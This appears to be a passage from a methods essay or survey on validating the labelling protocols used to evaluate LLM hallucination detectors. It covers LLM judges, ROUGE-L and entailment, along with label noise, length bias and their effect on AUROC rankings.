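The right criterion depends on the task. Faithfulness suits summarisation, because a summary should stick to the document. In open-domain question answering, where the reference is often a word or two, faithfulness penalises an answer for adding something true. Valjakka and colleagues classify ROUGE-L, embedding similarity and the GPT-4 judge used by Farquhar and colleagues as faithfulness protocols, since none of them uses evidence beyond the reference. That classification seems too strict for the GPT-4 judge, which checks whether the answer means the same as the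 reference, the criterion in the middle column.

### Changing only the prompt

To measure the effect of the criterion, Valjakka and colleagues drew 300 questions in roughly equal parts from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA. Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each answered every question, giving 900 answers. One annotator labelled all the answers for factual correctness, starting from the reference and searching the web when the reference didn't settle a claim. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of them and agreed with the first on 271.

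They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The two humans reached 0.81, with a 95% interval from 0.73 to 0.88.

Seven LLM judges then labelled the same answers under three prompts. The faithfulness prompt defines a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or doesn't support. The factual prompt distinguishes "absent from reference" from "contradicted by reference" and gives the judge a decision tree to follow. An extended factual prompt adds rules for edge cases, such as references that are themselves refusals, but it brought no consistent improvement. The table gives the kappa between some of the label sources and the main annotator for each answering model.

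| Label source | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.4, factual prompt | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini, faithfulness prompt | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5-mini, factual prompt | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness prompt | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual prompt | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
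| Llama-3-8B, faithfulness prompt | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3-8B, factual prompt | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| ROUGE-L, threshold tuned on these answers | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Strict entailment | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

GPT-5.4's labels for Mistral's answers show how much labels can depend on the prompt. The annotator labelled 153 of the 300 answers as hallucinations. Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged all 153, but also 144 of the 147 good answers. It agreed with the annotator on 52% of answers, compared with 51% expected by chance. Under the factual prompt, it made 57 errors, so it agreed on 81%.

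Claude Opus 4.7's labels hardly changed, although it received the same instructions as GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 may have applied the faithfulness prompt literally and Claude loosely, in which case GPT-5.4's labels were right by the criterion it was given. Nobody has labelled these answers by hand for faithfulness, so we can't tell from the data which model was the better judge under that prompt.

The factual prompt is also longer and more structured than the faithfulness prompt, which could have explained the gain. Valjakka and colleagues tested this by writing a short and a structured version of each prompt and running all four with GPT-5-mini. Kappa was 0.41 for the short faithfulness prompt and 0.31 for the structured one, compared with 0.71 for the short factual prompt and 0.74 for the structured one. Changing the criterion altered about a third of the labels, while changing the structure of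 the factual prompt altered 4%. In a separate experiment, they removed the added material from answers before a judge assessed them with the faithfulness prompt, and the share of good answers it rejected fell from 53% to 23%.

Strict entailment is the purest faithfulness protocol in the study. An entailment model estimates the probability that an answer follows from the reference and rejects the answer if that probability is below 0.5. It rejected 468 of the 499 good answers.

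A suitable prompt isn't enough either. Llama-3-8B passed all six simple cases that tested whether judges could follow the factual prompt, but it missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations in Mistral's real answers.

The study has limits that matter to anyone reusing its judges. The main labels come from one person, the answering models are small, and 258 of the 900 answers hit the length limit and broke off mid-text. The judges' agreement with the annotator also falls as answers get longer. Under the factual prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Even a good judge's errors can therefore depend on length, so shared bias remains possible.

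### What the other human studies validated

In *The Illusion of Progress*, the annotators sorted 200 of Mistral's answers to real search queries into correct, incorrect or refusal. Measured against those labels, the LLM judge and ROUGE-L (with a threshold of 0.3) each flagged 95.7% of the hallucinations, so their recall was the same. Precision, the share of flagged answers that were hallucinations, was 0.74 for the judge and 0.40 for ROUGE-L. For every 100 hallucinations, the judge therefore flagged about 34 good answers and ROUGE-L about 143. The paper's discussion describes ROUGE as precise but prone to missing hallucinations, which is the opposite of what its table and abstract report.

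These figures probably exaggerate ROUGE-L's overall error rate, because the researchers deliberately included many answers on which it and the judge disagreed. Including many disagreements is an efficient way to find out which of two protocols to trust, but estimating either one's error rate requires a random sample.

Santilli and colleagues compared labelling protocols with human annotations of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 450 randomly chosen questions from three datasets. An LLM judge and AlignScore agreed best with the annotators, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1, which accepts an answer if it contains every word of the reference in order. The usual F-score version of ROUGE-L did much worse, and its best threshold varied with the dataset and with how wordy the answers were. The ranking of the detectors was more stable across the three protocols that matched the annotators best.

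The F-score penalises long answers even when they contain the reference. As in the *Pride and Prejudice* example, an answer of n words that contains a one-word reference once scores 2/(n + 1). This is at least 0.5 only if the answer has three words or fewer. A threshold of 0.3 allows five words and a threshold of 0.1 allows nineteen. With one-word references, then, an answer passes ROUGE-L only if it contains the right word and is short enough. Santilli and colleagues had told the models to answer in a complete sentence, which almost always exceeds the stricter limits.

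The length limit also explains why ROUGE-L errs in opposite directions in different studies. Janiak and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3, and most of ROUGE-L's errors were rejections of good answers. Valjakka and colleagues tuned the threshold to match their annotator, which lowered it to between 0.03 and 0.07 and nearly removed the length limit. Most of the errors were then acceptances of bad answers, presumably because those answers contained words from the reference. On Mistral's answers, ROUGE-L missed 83 hallucinations and wrongly flagged 6 good answers.

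The three studies validate different things. A judge that matches Santilli and colleagues' annotators will accept "Paris, founded in 1887", because those annotators were supposed to accept it. That agreement therefore can't validate a claim about factual correctness.

### A labeller that left every detector near chance

In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) ran four detectors on two three-billion-parameter models, compressed to fit on consumer hardware. For TruthfulQA they used a common labeller that compares the words of an answer with the dataset's multiple-choice options. All four detectors scored between 0.46 and 0.59 on both models, and seven of the eight 95% intervals included 0.5.

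They attribute the result to the labeller because the same detectors scored 0.69–0.89 on TriviaQA, and because the labeller accepted about 60% of the TruthfulQA answers, although published accuracy for models of this size is below 30%.

Both reasons are weaker than they look. The published figures come from multiple-choice tests, whereas these models wrote free answers. In the data from Valjakka and colleagues, the human annotator accepted 69% of free answers to TruthfulQA questions, though the models were larger and the annotator accepted vague answers. On TriviaQA, Mittal and Mittal used a different labeller, based on exact matches with some allowance for word overlap. It accepted 12 of 200 answers from one model and 5 of 200 from the other. Ielanskyi and colleagues, using LLM judges, put the accuracy of the small model Phi-3.5 on TriviaQA at 58%. Mittal and Mittal's TriviaQA labeller therefore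 probably rejected many correct answers. The high AUROCs cited in the detectors' defence were calculated from these doubtful labels, with very few accepted answers.

The dataset could also be at fault, since uncertainty methods miss falsehoods that models repeat confidently. Ielanskyi and colleagues left it out of their overall results because they couldn't say what kind of uncertainty its labels correspond to. Reading a hundred answers would show how much of the problem comes from the labels. Comparing the apparent accuracy with published figures is still a good, easy way to spot possible problems, provided the figures are for the same task.

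### Counting tests instead of protocols

Suppose a list of protocols contains five ROUGE variants, including ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, and one LLM judge. A detector that is near-best under all the ROUGE variants and poor under the judge passes five of the six protocols. If the ROUGE variants amount to one test, it passes one of two. Duplicates make little difference to a strict worst-case claim, but they distort averages, performance profiles and the reported number of protocols passed.

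Ielanskyi and colleagues compared protocols using two matrices. The first shows how well each protocol's scores separate the answers that another protocol accepts from those it rejects. The second gives the Spearman correlation between two protocols' rankings of the detectors, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The ROUGE variants often agreed closely on labels. On the reading-comprehension datasets CoQA and SQuAD, the rankings differed mainly between the LLM judges and the word-overlap measures.

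The ROUGE variants agree because most reference answers have only one or two words. With a one-word reference, ROUGE-1, which counts matching words in any order, and ROUGE-L give the same score. With a two-word reference, they differ only if the answer reverses the words. For example, "Austen, Jane" scores 1 on ROUGE-1 and 0.5 on ROUGE-L against "Jane Austen". Five such variants therefore amount to about one test. Changing the threshold changes the labels, but each version still applies the same length limit, more loosely or more tightly.

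ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of words, and BLEU ranked the detectors differently from the rest of the family and closer to the judges. Ielanskyi and colleagues traced much of this difference to the standard software, which returns zero whenever the answer or the reference is too short to contain a pair of words (or, for BLEU, a run of four). If the reference is "Paris", for example, the answer "Paris" scores zero under ROUGE-2 and is labelled a hallucination. An author looking only at the matrix would miss this and might add ROUGE-2 as an independent test.

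LLM judges also overlap, though less completely. If half the answers are hallucinated and two judges err independently, at similar rates on good and bad answers, the kappa between them is the product of their kappas with the truth. In the data from Valjakka and colleagues, the four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic have an average kappa of about 0.71 with the human annotator under the factual prompt, so if their errors were independent, their kappa with each other would be about 0.50. The observed kappas between judges range from 0.72 to 0.88, with a mean of 0.78. Some of the excess must come from the annotator's own mistakes, which lower every judge's apparent accuracy. But if we assume that each human has a kappa of 0.90 with the truth, which would produce the observed 0.81 between humans, the expected kappa between judges rises only to about 0.62. The judges therefore seem to share many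 errors, so the four of them count as fewer than four separate tests. Averaging over judges, as Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend, reduces the effect of errors that differ between judges but doesn't remove the errors they share.

Two protocols are duplicates if they make the same mistakes, which authors can check on a sample with human labels. High agreement alone doesn't show this, since two perfect protocols would agree on everything. Suppose two protocols each mislabel 30 of 200 answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, they should share about 4 or 5 of them (30 × 30 / 200). If they share 25, the second protocol adds almost nothing. Authors can run this check before seeing how the detectors did, whereas rank correlations require those results.

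### Results under a discredited protocol

Labelling by word overlap is still common in published papers, so authors will often have results under a protocol that has failed validation. Should a poor result under that protocol count against a detector?

There is a good case against counting a labelling protocol as a separate test when it rejects almost every answer, because the gap to best in such a cell doesn't measure how well a detector finds false answers. Under the faithfulness prompt, for example, GPT-5.4 accepted only three of Mistral's 300 answers, although 147 were good. A perfect detector would rank all 153 real hallucinations above the good answers. Unless something else singled out the three accepted answers, they would fall at random among the good ones, and the detector's AUROC against these labels would be about 0.76. A detector that happened to give those three answers its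 lowest scores would reach 1.0, however badly it ordered the other 297.

There are three arguments for counting a discredited protocol such as ROUGE-L. First, ROUGE-L is in common use, so if an author claims near-best performance "under every labelling protocol in common use", the claim is false when the detector falls far short of the best one under ROUGE-L. Second, a protocol is discredited only for a particular purpose. Strict entailment is a very poor measure of factual correctness in trivia questions, but a user of a summarisation tool may want something like it. Third, every protocol has known faults, so an author who is allowed to dismiss one after a bad result will usually find a true reason for doing so.

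Success under a discredited protocol is also hard to interpret, because it may show only that the detector and the labels share a bias, such as a tendency to treat long answers as false. The result has some value for comparison with older papers and for readers who still trust ROUGE, but it isn't further evidence that the detector finds false answers.

An author who counts success under ROUGE-L in a detector's favour has to count failure against it. Otherwise, adding ROUGE-L to the list of protocols can only help the detector, and including it is no evidence of robustness. Whether results under a discredited protocol count at all depends on the claim. If the claim is "near-best at detecting factually false answers", they count neither for nor against the detector, and the author can report them separately. If the claim is "near-best whichever common protocol a reader prefers", they count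 both ways, and the author has to include every common protocol, even the discredited ones.

Researchers can also test directly how label errors affect a detector's score. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) released a human-annotated benchmark for answers based on retrieved documents, along with three extra sets of labels whose errors depend on the sample. Researchers can compare a detector's score under the human labels with its score under each extra set and trace a difference to the label errors.

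### An admission procedure

These steps are for a claim about detecting hallucinations. A claim about protocols in common use needs a survey of the literature instead.

1. Name the criterion. State whether an answer with a true addition counts as a hallucination, whether one with a false addition does, and what happens to refusals. Remove any protocol whose prompt or formula applies a different criterion.

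2. Validate each remaining protocol on a random sample of answers that people have labelled by that criterion. One sample serves for all the protocols. With a kappa near 0.7 and balanced labels, 200 answers give a 95% interval of about ±0.10, and 100 answers about ±0.14. That is enough to tell a good judge from ROUGE-L, though not to rank two good judges. Report false alarms and misses separately, and check whether errors increase with answer length. Repeat the validation for each new task. Ielanskyi and colleagues tried judges on a writing task whose constraints a program can check exactly, and only the largest judges with an adapted prompt ranked detectors at all like the exact check did.

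3. Drop duplicates. Where two protocols make mostly the same mistakes, keep the one that agrees better with the human labels.

4. Fix the list before computing any detector's AUROC. Record the exact prompts, thresholds, model versions and sampling settings, as well as the minimum kappa for admission. A hosted judge can change without notice, so save its labels.

The minimum kappa is a convention, like the tolerance. If it is set at 0.6, no word-overlap or entailment protocol in the data from Valjakka and colleagues qualifies for any answering model, even with thresholds tuned to the human labels. The four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic all qualify under the factual prompt, although GPT-5-nano only just does so on Mistral's answers, at 0.601. Qwen2.5-7B qualifies as a judge of Gemma's answers but not of Llama's or Mistral's, so a protocol's validity can differ between cells. Claude Opus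 4.7 would also meet the minimum under the faithfulness prompt, but the first step has already removed that combination because the prompt has the judge assess the wrong property.

Three of the four admitted judges come from OpenAI, and all four seem to share errors, so a cautious author might keep only one judge from each company. A claim about "every protocol" would then cover two LLM judges instead of six protocols, which is less impressive but easier to defend.

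## How labelling errors favour some detectors over others

Even a judge that passes validation mislabels some answers, as GPT-5.4 did with about a fifth of Mistral's answers in the data from Valjakka and colleagues. Random errors push all the AUROCs closer together, so a mediocre detector can pass as near-best. A detector can also rank above better ones if the errors are concentrated on answers it already scores high.

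### Random errors shrink every gap

AUROC compares each answer labelled hallucinated with each answer labelled correct. Suppose that half the answers are hallucinated and that the labelling protocol flips each label with probability p, regardless of the detector's score. Let A be the AUROC under the true labels. The pairs fall into four kinds, depending on whether each of the two labels is right or wrong.

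| Truth about the answer labelled hallucinated | Truth about the answer labelled correct | Share of pairs | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| hallucinated | correct | (1 − p)² | A |
| correct | correct | p(1 − p) | 0.5 |
| hallucinated | hallucinated | p(1 − p) | 0.5 |
| correct | hallucinated | p² | 1 − A |

In the middle rows both answers belong to the same true class, so either is equally likely to score higher. Multiplying the last two columns and adding up gives

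measured AUROC = A(1 − p)² + p(1 − p) + (1 − A)p² = A(1 − 2p) + p

Ielanskyi and colleagues derive this formula for balanced classes. The final term, p, is the same for every detector, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another, leaving the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2p. At p = 0.3, scores of 0.85 and 0.75 become 0.64 and 0.60. The true gap of 0.10 exceeds a tolerance of 0.05, but the measured gap of 0.04 is within it.

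Real test sets are rarely balanced, and many protocols make one kind of error more often than the other. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove the general version:

measured AUROC = A(1 − α − β) + (α + β)/2

Here α is the share of answers labelled hallucinated that are really correct, and β is the share of answers labelled correct that are really hallucinated. Both depend on how common hallucinations are. If a share π of the answers is hallucinated, and the protocol misses a hallucination with probability m and flags a correct answer with probability f, then

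q = π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f

α = (1 − π)f / q

β = πm / (1 − q)

where q is the share of answers that the protocol labels as hallucinated. Take a protocol that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of answer. With balanced classes, it shrinks a gap of 0.10 to 0.08. If only one answer in ten is hallucinated, half of the answers it flags are false alarms (α = 0.5, β = 0.01), and the same gap shrinks to 0.049. So 90% accuracy is not much comfort when hallucinations are rare.

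One protocol in use labels answers by ROUGE-L, with the threshold tuned to match Valjakka and colleagues' annotator. On Mistral's answers, it missed 83 of 153 hallucinations and flagged 6 of 147 good answers, so α is 6/76 and β is 83/224. If these errors were unrelated to the detectors' scores, a true gap of 0.10 would be measured as 0.055.

Noisy labels therefore make a near-best result easier to get, so an author who wants one has no incentive to clean them up. But noise also makes the floor harder to reach. In the example with p = 0.3, both detectors score below a floor of 0.65, although their true AUROCs are well above it.

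An author with a human-labelled sample can estimate the flip rates α and β and divide the measured gaps by 1 − α − β. If the classes are balanced and the flip rates are equal, this divisor equals Cohen's kappa between the labels and the truth. At a kappa of 0.6, a measured gap of 0.02 then corresponds to a true gap of 0.033. The correction is valid only if the labelling errors are unrelated to the detectors' scores, but they are often related.

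### When the detector and the labels share a bias

In this example, 50 answers are short and 50 are long, and half of each group is hallucinated. An ideal detector gives every hallucinated answer a score of 1 and every correct answer a score of 0. A useless detector gives every long answer 1 and every short answer 0. AUROC counts a tie between an answer labelled hallucinated and one labelled correct as half a success. The table shows both detectors' AUROCs under three sets of labels.

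| Labels | Ideal detector | Length detector |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 25 of the 50 correct answers mislabelled, chosen at random | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| The 25 long correct answers mislabelled | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The last two rows contain the same number of errors, all in the same direction. Random errors reduce the gap from 0.50 to 0.33, but errors that depend on length remove it. The length detector gains equally from two kinds of pair. In the first, both answers are correct but the long one is wrongly labelled a hallucination. The length detector always scores the long answer higher, so its success rate on these pairs is 100%, compared with 50% under random errors. In the second, a real hallucination is paired with a correct answer. Only short answers are still labelled "correct", so the length detector scores the hallucination higher if it is long and ties if it is short.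 Its success rate on these pairs rises from 50% to 75%, and there are twice as many of these pairs as of the first kind.

Santilli and colleagues make the general argument by splitting the measured AUROC into the same four kinds of pair, without assuming that the chances in the last column stay at A, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 − A. If an answer's score helps to predict whether the protocol will mislabel it, all four chances can change, by different amounts for different detectors. A detector normally doesn't use the labels and a protocol doesn't use the scores, so the link has to come from some property of the question or answer that both causes labelling errors and affects the score. They work through the example of length. Rare words could be another such property, since they can raise a model's uncertainty and also reduce the answer's overlap with the reference.

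They conclude that a detector's measured AUROC exceeds its true AUROC when the protocol's errors agree with its scores. This is slightly too strong, because their argument shows only that the measured AUROC exceeds what random errors would have produced, which for any useful detector is already below the true AUROC. A favoured detector's measured AUROC can therefore be lower than its true AUROC and still gain on its rivals, as long as theirs drop more.

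Ielanskyi and colleagues offer a decomposition for biased labels:

measured AUROC = A₁(1 − α)(1 − β) − A₂αβ + (α + β)/2

A₁ is the AUROC among correctly labelled answers and A₂ is the AUROC, under the true labels, among the mislabelled ones. In the formula, bias matters more when there are more errors and when the detector performs differently on the mislabelled answers. But the formula assumes a chance of 0.5 for pairs with one wrong label, and this assumption fails in the length example. For the last row of the table, the formula gives the length detector 0.67 instead of 0.83. Ielanskyi and colleagues' test on synthetic random data supports the formula for errors without this kind of dependence.

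### Length in real comparisons

Sequence probability, the product of an answer's token probabilities, falls as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a three-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.86 and a fifteen-token answer has one of 0.46. The ROUGE-L F-score also falls with length. A long correct answer is therefore likely to get both a high hallucination score from the detector and a "hallucinated" label from ROUGE-L, and the evaluation counts these two mistakes as agreement.

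Santilli and colleagues showed the size of the effect by comparing eight uncertainty methods while changing only the labels. The questions came from TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA, and the answers from Falcon 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and two versions of Mistral 7B. They labelled the answers with seven correctness functions, some at several thresholds. Their baselines were answer length in tokens and in characters. On average across datasets and models, these baselines were competitive under word-overlap and embedding labels but came last under AlignScore and the prompted LLM judge.

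The next table gives some of their Spearman correlations between a label of "correct" and the quantity at the top of each column. The detectors' scores are oriented so that higher means more confident.

| Labelling protocol | Answer length in tokens | Sequence probability | Probe trained on ROUGE-L labels | Probe trained on LLM-judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F-score, threshold 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
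| ROUGE-L F-score, threshold 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| BERTScore, threshold 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| SentenceBERT, threshold 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| ROUGE-L recall, threshold 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| AlignScore, threshold 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| LLM judge | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Sequence probability has a correlation of −0.9 with length. It does well under the protocols that penalise length but barely works under the three that don't. Labelling by embedding similarity doesn't avoid this problem, because BERTScore labels depend on length as much as ROUGE-L labels do.

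A probe can acquire the labels' bias more directly, because it is trained on them. Santilli and colleagues trained one probe on ROUGE-L labels and another on an LLM judge's verdicts. The first probe's confidence has a correlation of −0.7 with answer length, and the second's has none. Apparently the first learned to recognise long answers, which helps it predict ROUGE-L labels but is a poor way to find false statements. Each probe does better when tested on the kind of labels it was trained on, so training and testing a probe with the same labelling protocol gives it an advantage that unsupervised methods lack.

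One precaution is to use different labellers for the training and test data. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) uses Qwen2.5-32B to label the training data and Llama-3.1-70B to label the test data. This stops a probe from scoring higher by learning one labeller's quirks, but not from scoring higher by learning mistakes that both labellers make.

Removing length bias can leave other biases in place. Santilli and colleagues point out that ROUGE-L recall ignores extra words, so a model can score well by listing several candidate answers. A detector that scores such lists as uncertain would then be penalised for a correct judgement.

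### Comparing human and automated labels, detector by detector

Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, tested how far replacing human labels with automated ones distorts a ranking of uncertainty methods. They collected answers from four models to 100 TriviaQA questions and 200 AmbigQA questions, half of them ambiguous. One annotator labelled most of the answers, and a second also labelled two of the twelve sets of answers. Ilia and Aziz ranked seven uncertainty methods by AUROC against the human labels, then again using labels from a range of automated protocols. They grouped the protocols by F1 against the human labels: good (above 0.7), medium (0.3 to 0.7) and bad (below 0.3). The table shows two of the TriviaQA sets.

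| Answering model and method | Rank, human labels | AUROC, human labels | Change, good protocols | Change, medium | Change, bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, verbalised confidence | 1 | 0.92 | −0.11 | −0.22 | −0.19 |
| Llama 8B, semantic entropy | 4 | 0.76 | −0.03 | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| Llama 8B, semantic confidence | 7 | 0.69 | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Qwen 7B, semantic confidence | 1 | 0.82 | −0.08 | −0.18 | −0.11 |
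| Qwen 7B, normalised log-probability | 4 | 0.72 | −0.08 | +0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen 7B, predictive entropy | 7 | 0.67 | −0.05 | +0.08 | +0.29 |

(Verbalised confidence is the model's own statement of how sure it is. Semantic confidence is the rate at which sampled answers don't contradict the answer under test.)

Ilia and Aziz conclude that labelling errors misrepresent the most informative methods most. Random errors alone would produce part of this effect, because they lower a detector's score A by (α + β)(A − 0.5), which is largest for the best detector. For Llama under good protocols, setting α + β to 0.26 reproduces the top method's loss of 0.11 and predicts losses of 0.07 and 0.05 for the other two, whose observed losses are 0.03 and 0.07. With only 100 answers in each set, these gaps between predicted and observed losses could easily be chance.

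Random errors can't explain the last row, because they never raise the expected AUROC of a detector that is better than chance. Predictive entropy rises from 0.67 to an average of 0.96 under bad protocols, where its average rank is 1.3, although it ranks last under human labels. Length is a plausible cause, but probably not the only one, because length-normalised log-probability rises by 0.23 in the same set.

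Protocols with similar F1 also ranked the methods quite differently, even when F1 was between 0.8 and 0.9. On Llama 8B's TriviaQA answers, ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.1 had about the same F1 as two LLM judges but seemed to penalise verbalised confidence more. F1 counts labelling errors but doesn't take into account how a detector scored the mislabelled answers. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend validating a protocol within the comparison it will be used for, by computing each detector's AUROC under both human and automated labels on the same sample. Of 67 relevant papers they found in the ACL Anthology, a collection of language-technology papers, 61 used automated labels, and only 14 of those did even the simpler check of validating the labels against human ones.

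The four kinds of pair suggest another check on the same sample. Among the answers that people labelled as correct, the check measures how well the detector's score separates those the protocol mislabelled from the rest. The AUROC for this separation should be about 0.5 if the errors are unrelated to the score. In the invented example, it is 1 for the length detector. The same check can then be run on the hallucinated answers. Samples of ordinary size will reveal only large biases, because with 15 mislabelled answers and 85 correctly labelled ones, the 95% interval around 0.5 is about ±0.16.

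### Picking the protocol that flatters a method

An author who chooses the protocol after seeing the results can exploit both random errors and shared bias. To measure the possible gain, Ielanskyi and colleagues took fourteen scores, including two that only measure length, and counted how often each reached the top three on question-answering data. They computed a reference figure by averaging over several LLM judges, then searched for the correctness function and settings that made each score look best.

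| Score | Top-three frequency, reference | Top-three frequency, most flattering protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum token probability | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Sequence probability of the greedy answer | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Length of the answer | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| EigenScore | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| TokenSAR | 0.062 | 0.062 |

Minimum token probability, which uses only the least likely token in an answer, gains the most. Its frequency quadruples, although the method is unchanged. TokenSAR, which weights tokens by their relevance to the meaning, gains nothing. The two columns may not cover the same cases, because perplexity's 0.125 fits a count out of sixteen, but its 0.444 is four ninths.

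Answer length ranks in the top three in almost a third of cases even in the reference column, but it ranked last under LLM judges in Santilli and colleagues' experiment. The datasets, models and answer styles differed. On some tasks longer answers may really be wrong more often, in which case a correlation with length isn't a flaw in the labels.

Requiring near-best results under every protocol on a fixed list prevents this kind of selection, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the listed protocols share. If they all mislabel long correct answers, the length detector from the invented example ties for first place under each. A list containing ROUGE-L and an LLM judge with a faithfulness prompt could come close to sharing this bias, because such a judge penalises true extra detail, which makes an answer longer.

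Bias is especially hard to see when the same LLM is both the judge and part of the detector. Santilli and colleagues warn that the judge's errors will probably correlate with the detector's scores, though they expect the effect to be limited because good judges make few errors. Chen and colleagues show in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* how large this effect can get when errors are common. They scored detectors on answers based on retrieved documents, first with human labels, then with 15% of those labels flipped at random, and then with labels from an LLM judge. The table gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, because several of these detectors output only yes or no.

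| Test labels | LLM judge with a few examples | LLM judge with an optimised prompt | SelfCheckGPT using Claude | Fine-tuned Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.692 | 0.670 | 0.675 | 0.663 |
| Human, 15% flipped at random | 0.613 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.620 |
| LLM judge | 0.929 | 0.912 | 0.763 | 0.708 |

All four detectors are within 0.03 of each other with human labels, but the fine-tuned model is 0.22 behind with the judge's labels. Those labels appear to come from the basic version of the same judge, since both have an accuracy of 74.9% against the human labels, and the two leading detectors use variants of its prompt. About a quarter of the judge's labels are wrong, and the variants are presumably wrong about many of the same answers. When labels are flipped at random instead, all four detectors are within 0.013 of each other and the fine-tuned model is slightly ahead.

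Labelling errors that depend on the answer don't always favour some detectors over others. When Chen and colleagues used labels from annotators who had disagreed with the majority, at the same 15% error rate, the F1 scores changed by at most 0.014. They suspect that people disagree mostly about hard cases, on which detectors err in both directions.

Using a judge from another company helps only partly, because judges from different companies share some errors. For a detector built around an LLM, the comparison on the human-labelled sample is more trustworthy, even if the sample is small.

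### Averaging over several judges

An LLM judge's verdict can change with the prompt, the model or a second run. Ielanskyi and colleagues propose collecting verdicts from several judges and prompts, computing a detector's AUROC against each set while keeping its scores fixed, and reporting the mean. They used judges from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek families, with two prompts and two sampling temperatures, at a total cost of about $40.

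With a single judge, the standard deviation of a detector's AUROC reached 0.04, which gives a 95% interval of roughly ±0.08, wider than most of the disputed gaps between detectors. Using four judges cut the standard deviation by about half, and using more than ten reduced it little further.

Ielanskyi and colleagues computed 14 AUROCs, one per judge run, then repeatedly drew n of them at random with replacement and took the mean. The standard deviation of that mean has to fall with the square root of n, from 0.04 with one draw to 0.02 with four, 0.013 with ten and 0.011 with fourteen, even if all 14 runs share a bias. The calculation therefore shows how much the choice among these judges matters, but not how far their average is from the true AUROC.

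Averaging also leaves in the shrinkage caused by random errors. If judge k flips labels at rate pₖ, the mean of the AUROCs is A(1 − 2p̄) + p̄, where p̄ is the average flip rate. The mean is steadier than a single judge's result, but a true gap of 0.10 still appears as 0.06 if the judges are wrong 20% of the time. Taking a majority vote on each label could reduce the shrinkage. With three judges who make independent errors at that 20% rate, the majority would be wrong 10.4% of the time, and the gap would appear as 0.079.

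That calculation depends on independence, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found little of it. Nine LLMs from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items for which 100 people each had given an answer. Kohli estimated the number of effectively independent votes as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.39, the result is 2.2. However many such judges one adds, it can't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On 51 items, all nine were wrong. Kohli sampled evenly from items with low, medium and high human disagreement, so the figures may not carry over to short factual answers.

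Some labelling errors come from the reference itself. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most, and most had obvious faults. One asks who became Canada's prime minister "in November last year". Another, about several kinds of wild cat, has "(Wild) at" as its reference answer. Checking where judges disagree is an easy way to find such questions, but it misses those on which every judge follows the wrong reference.

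Averaging scores across judges can also hide how far a detector falls behind the best one. Suppose detector A scores 0.80 under one judge and 0.70 under another, B scores 0.70 and 0.80, and C scores 0.75 under both. C is 0.05 behind the best detector under each judge, yet all three average 0.75. This is harmless if the judges differ only by chance, but if they differ systematically, C is never the best choice, whichever judge is right. It makes sense to average over repeated runs of one judge with one prompt, and to treat judges or prompts with stable differences as separate protocols, each of which the detector has to pass.

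### Tasks with exact checks

For some tasks, a program can check whether an answer is right without a reference text, a threshold or a judge. Ielanskyi and colleagues used BigCodeBench, a set of Python problems with unit tests that run the generated code and check its behaviour. They counted an answer as correct only if it passed every test. They also used COLLIE, the writing task with constraints that a program can check.

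These tasks have no labelling errors whose bias a detector could share, so they can test whether its good results elsewhere were deserved. The sequence probability of the greedy answer, with no correction for length, did well on code, and so did EigenScore. EigenScore's dependence on length gave it an undeserved advantage under ROUGE-L, but a program doesn't fail unit tests merely because it is long. Length probably helps to predict failure on code because a longer program has more places to go wrong. Dividing by length, the standard remedy for length bias, made detectors worse in nearly all of Ielanskyi and colleagues' tasks.

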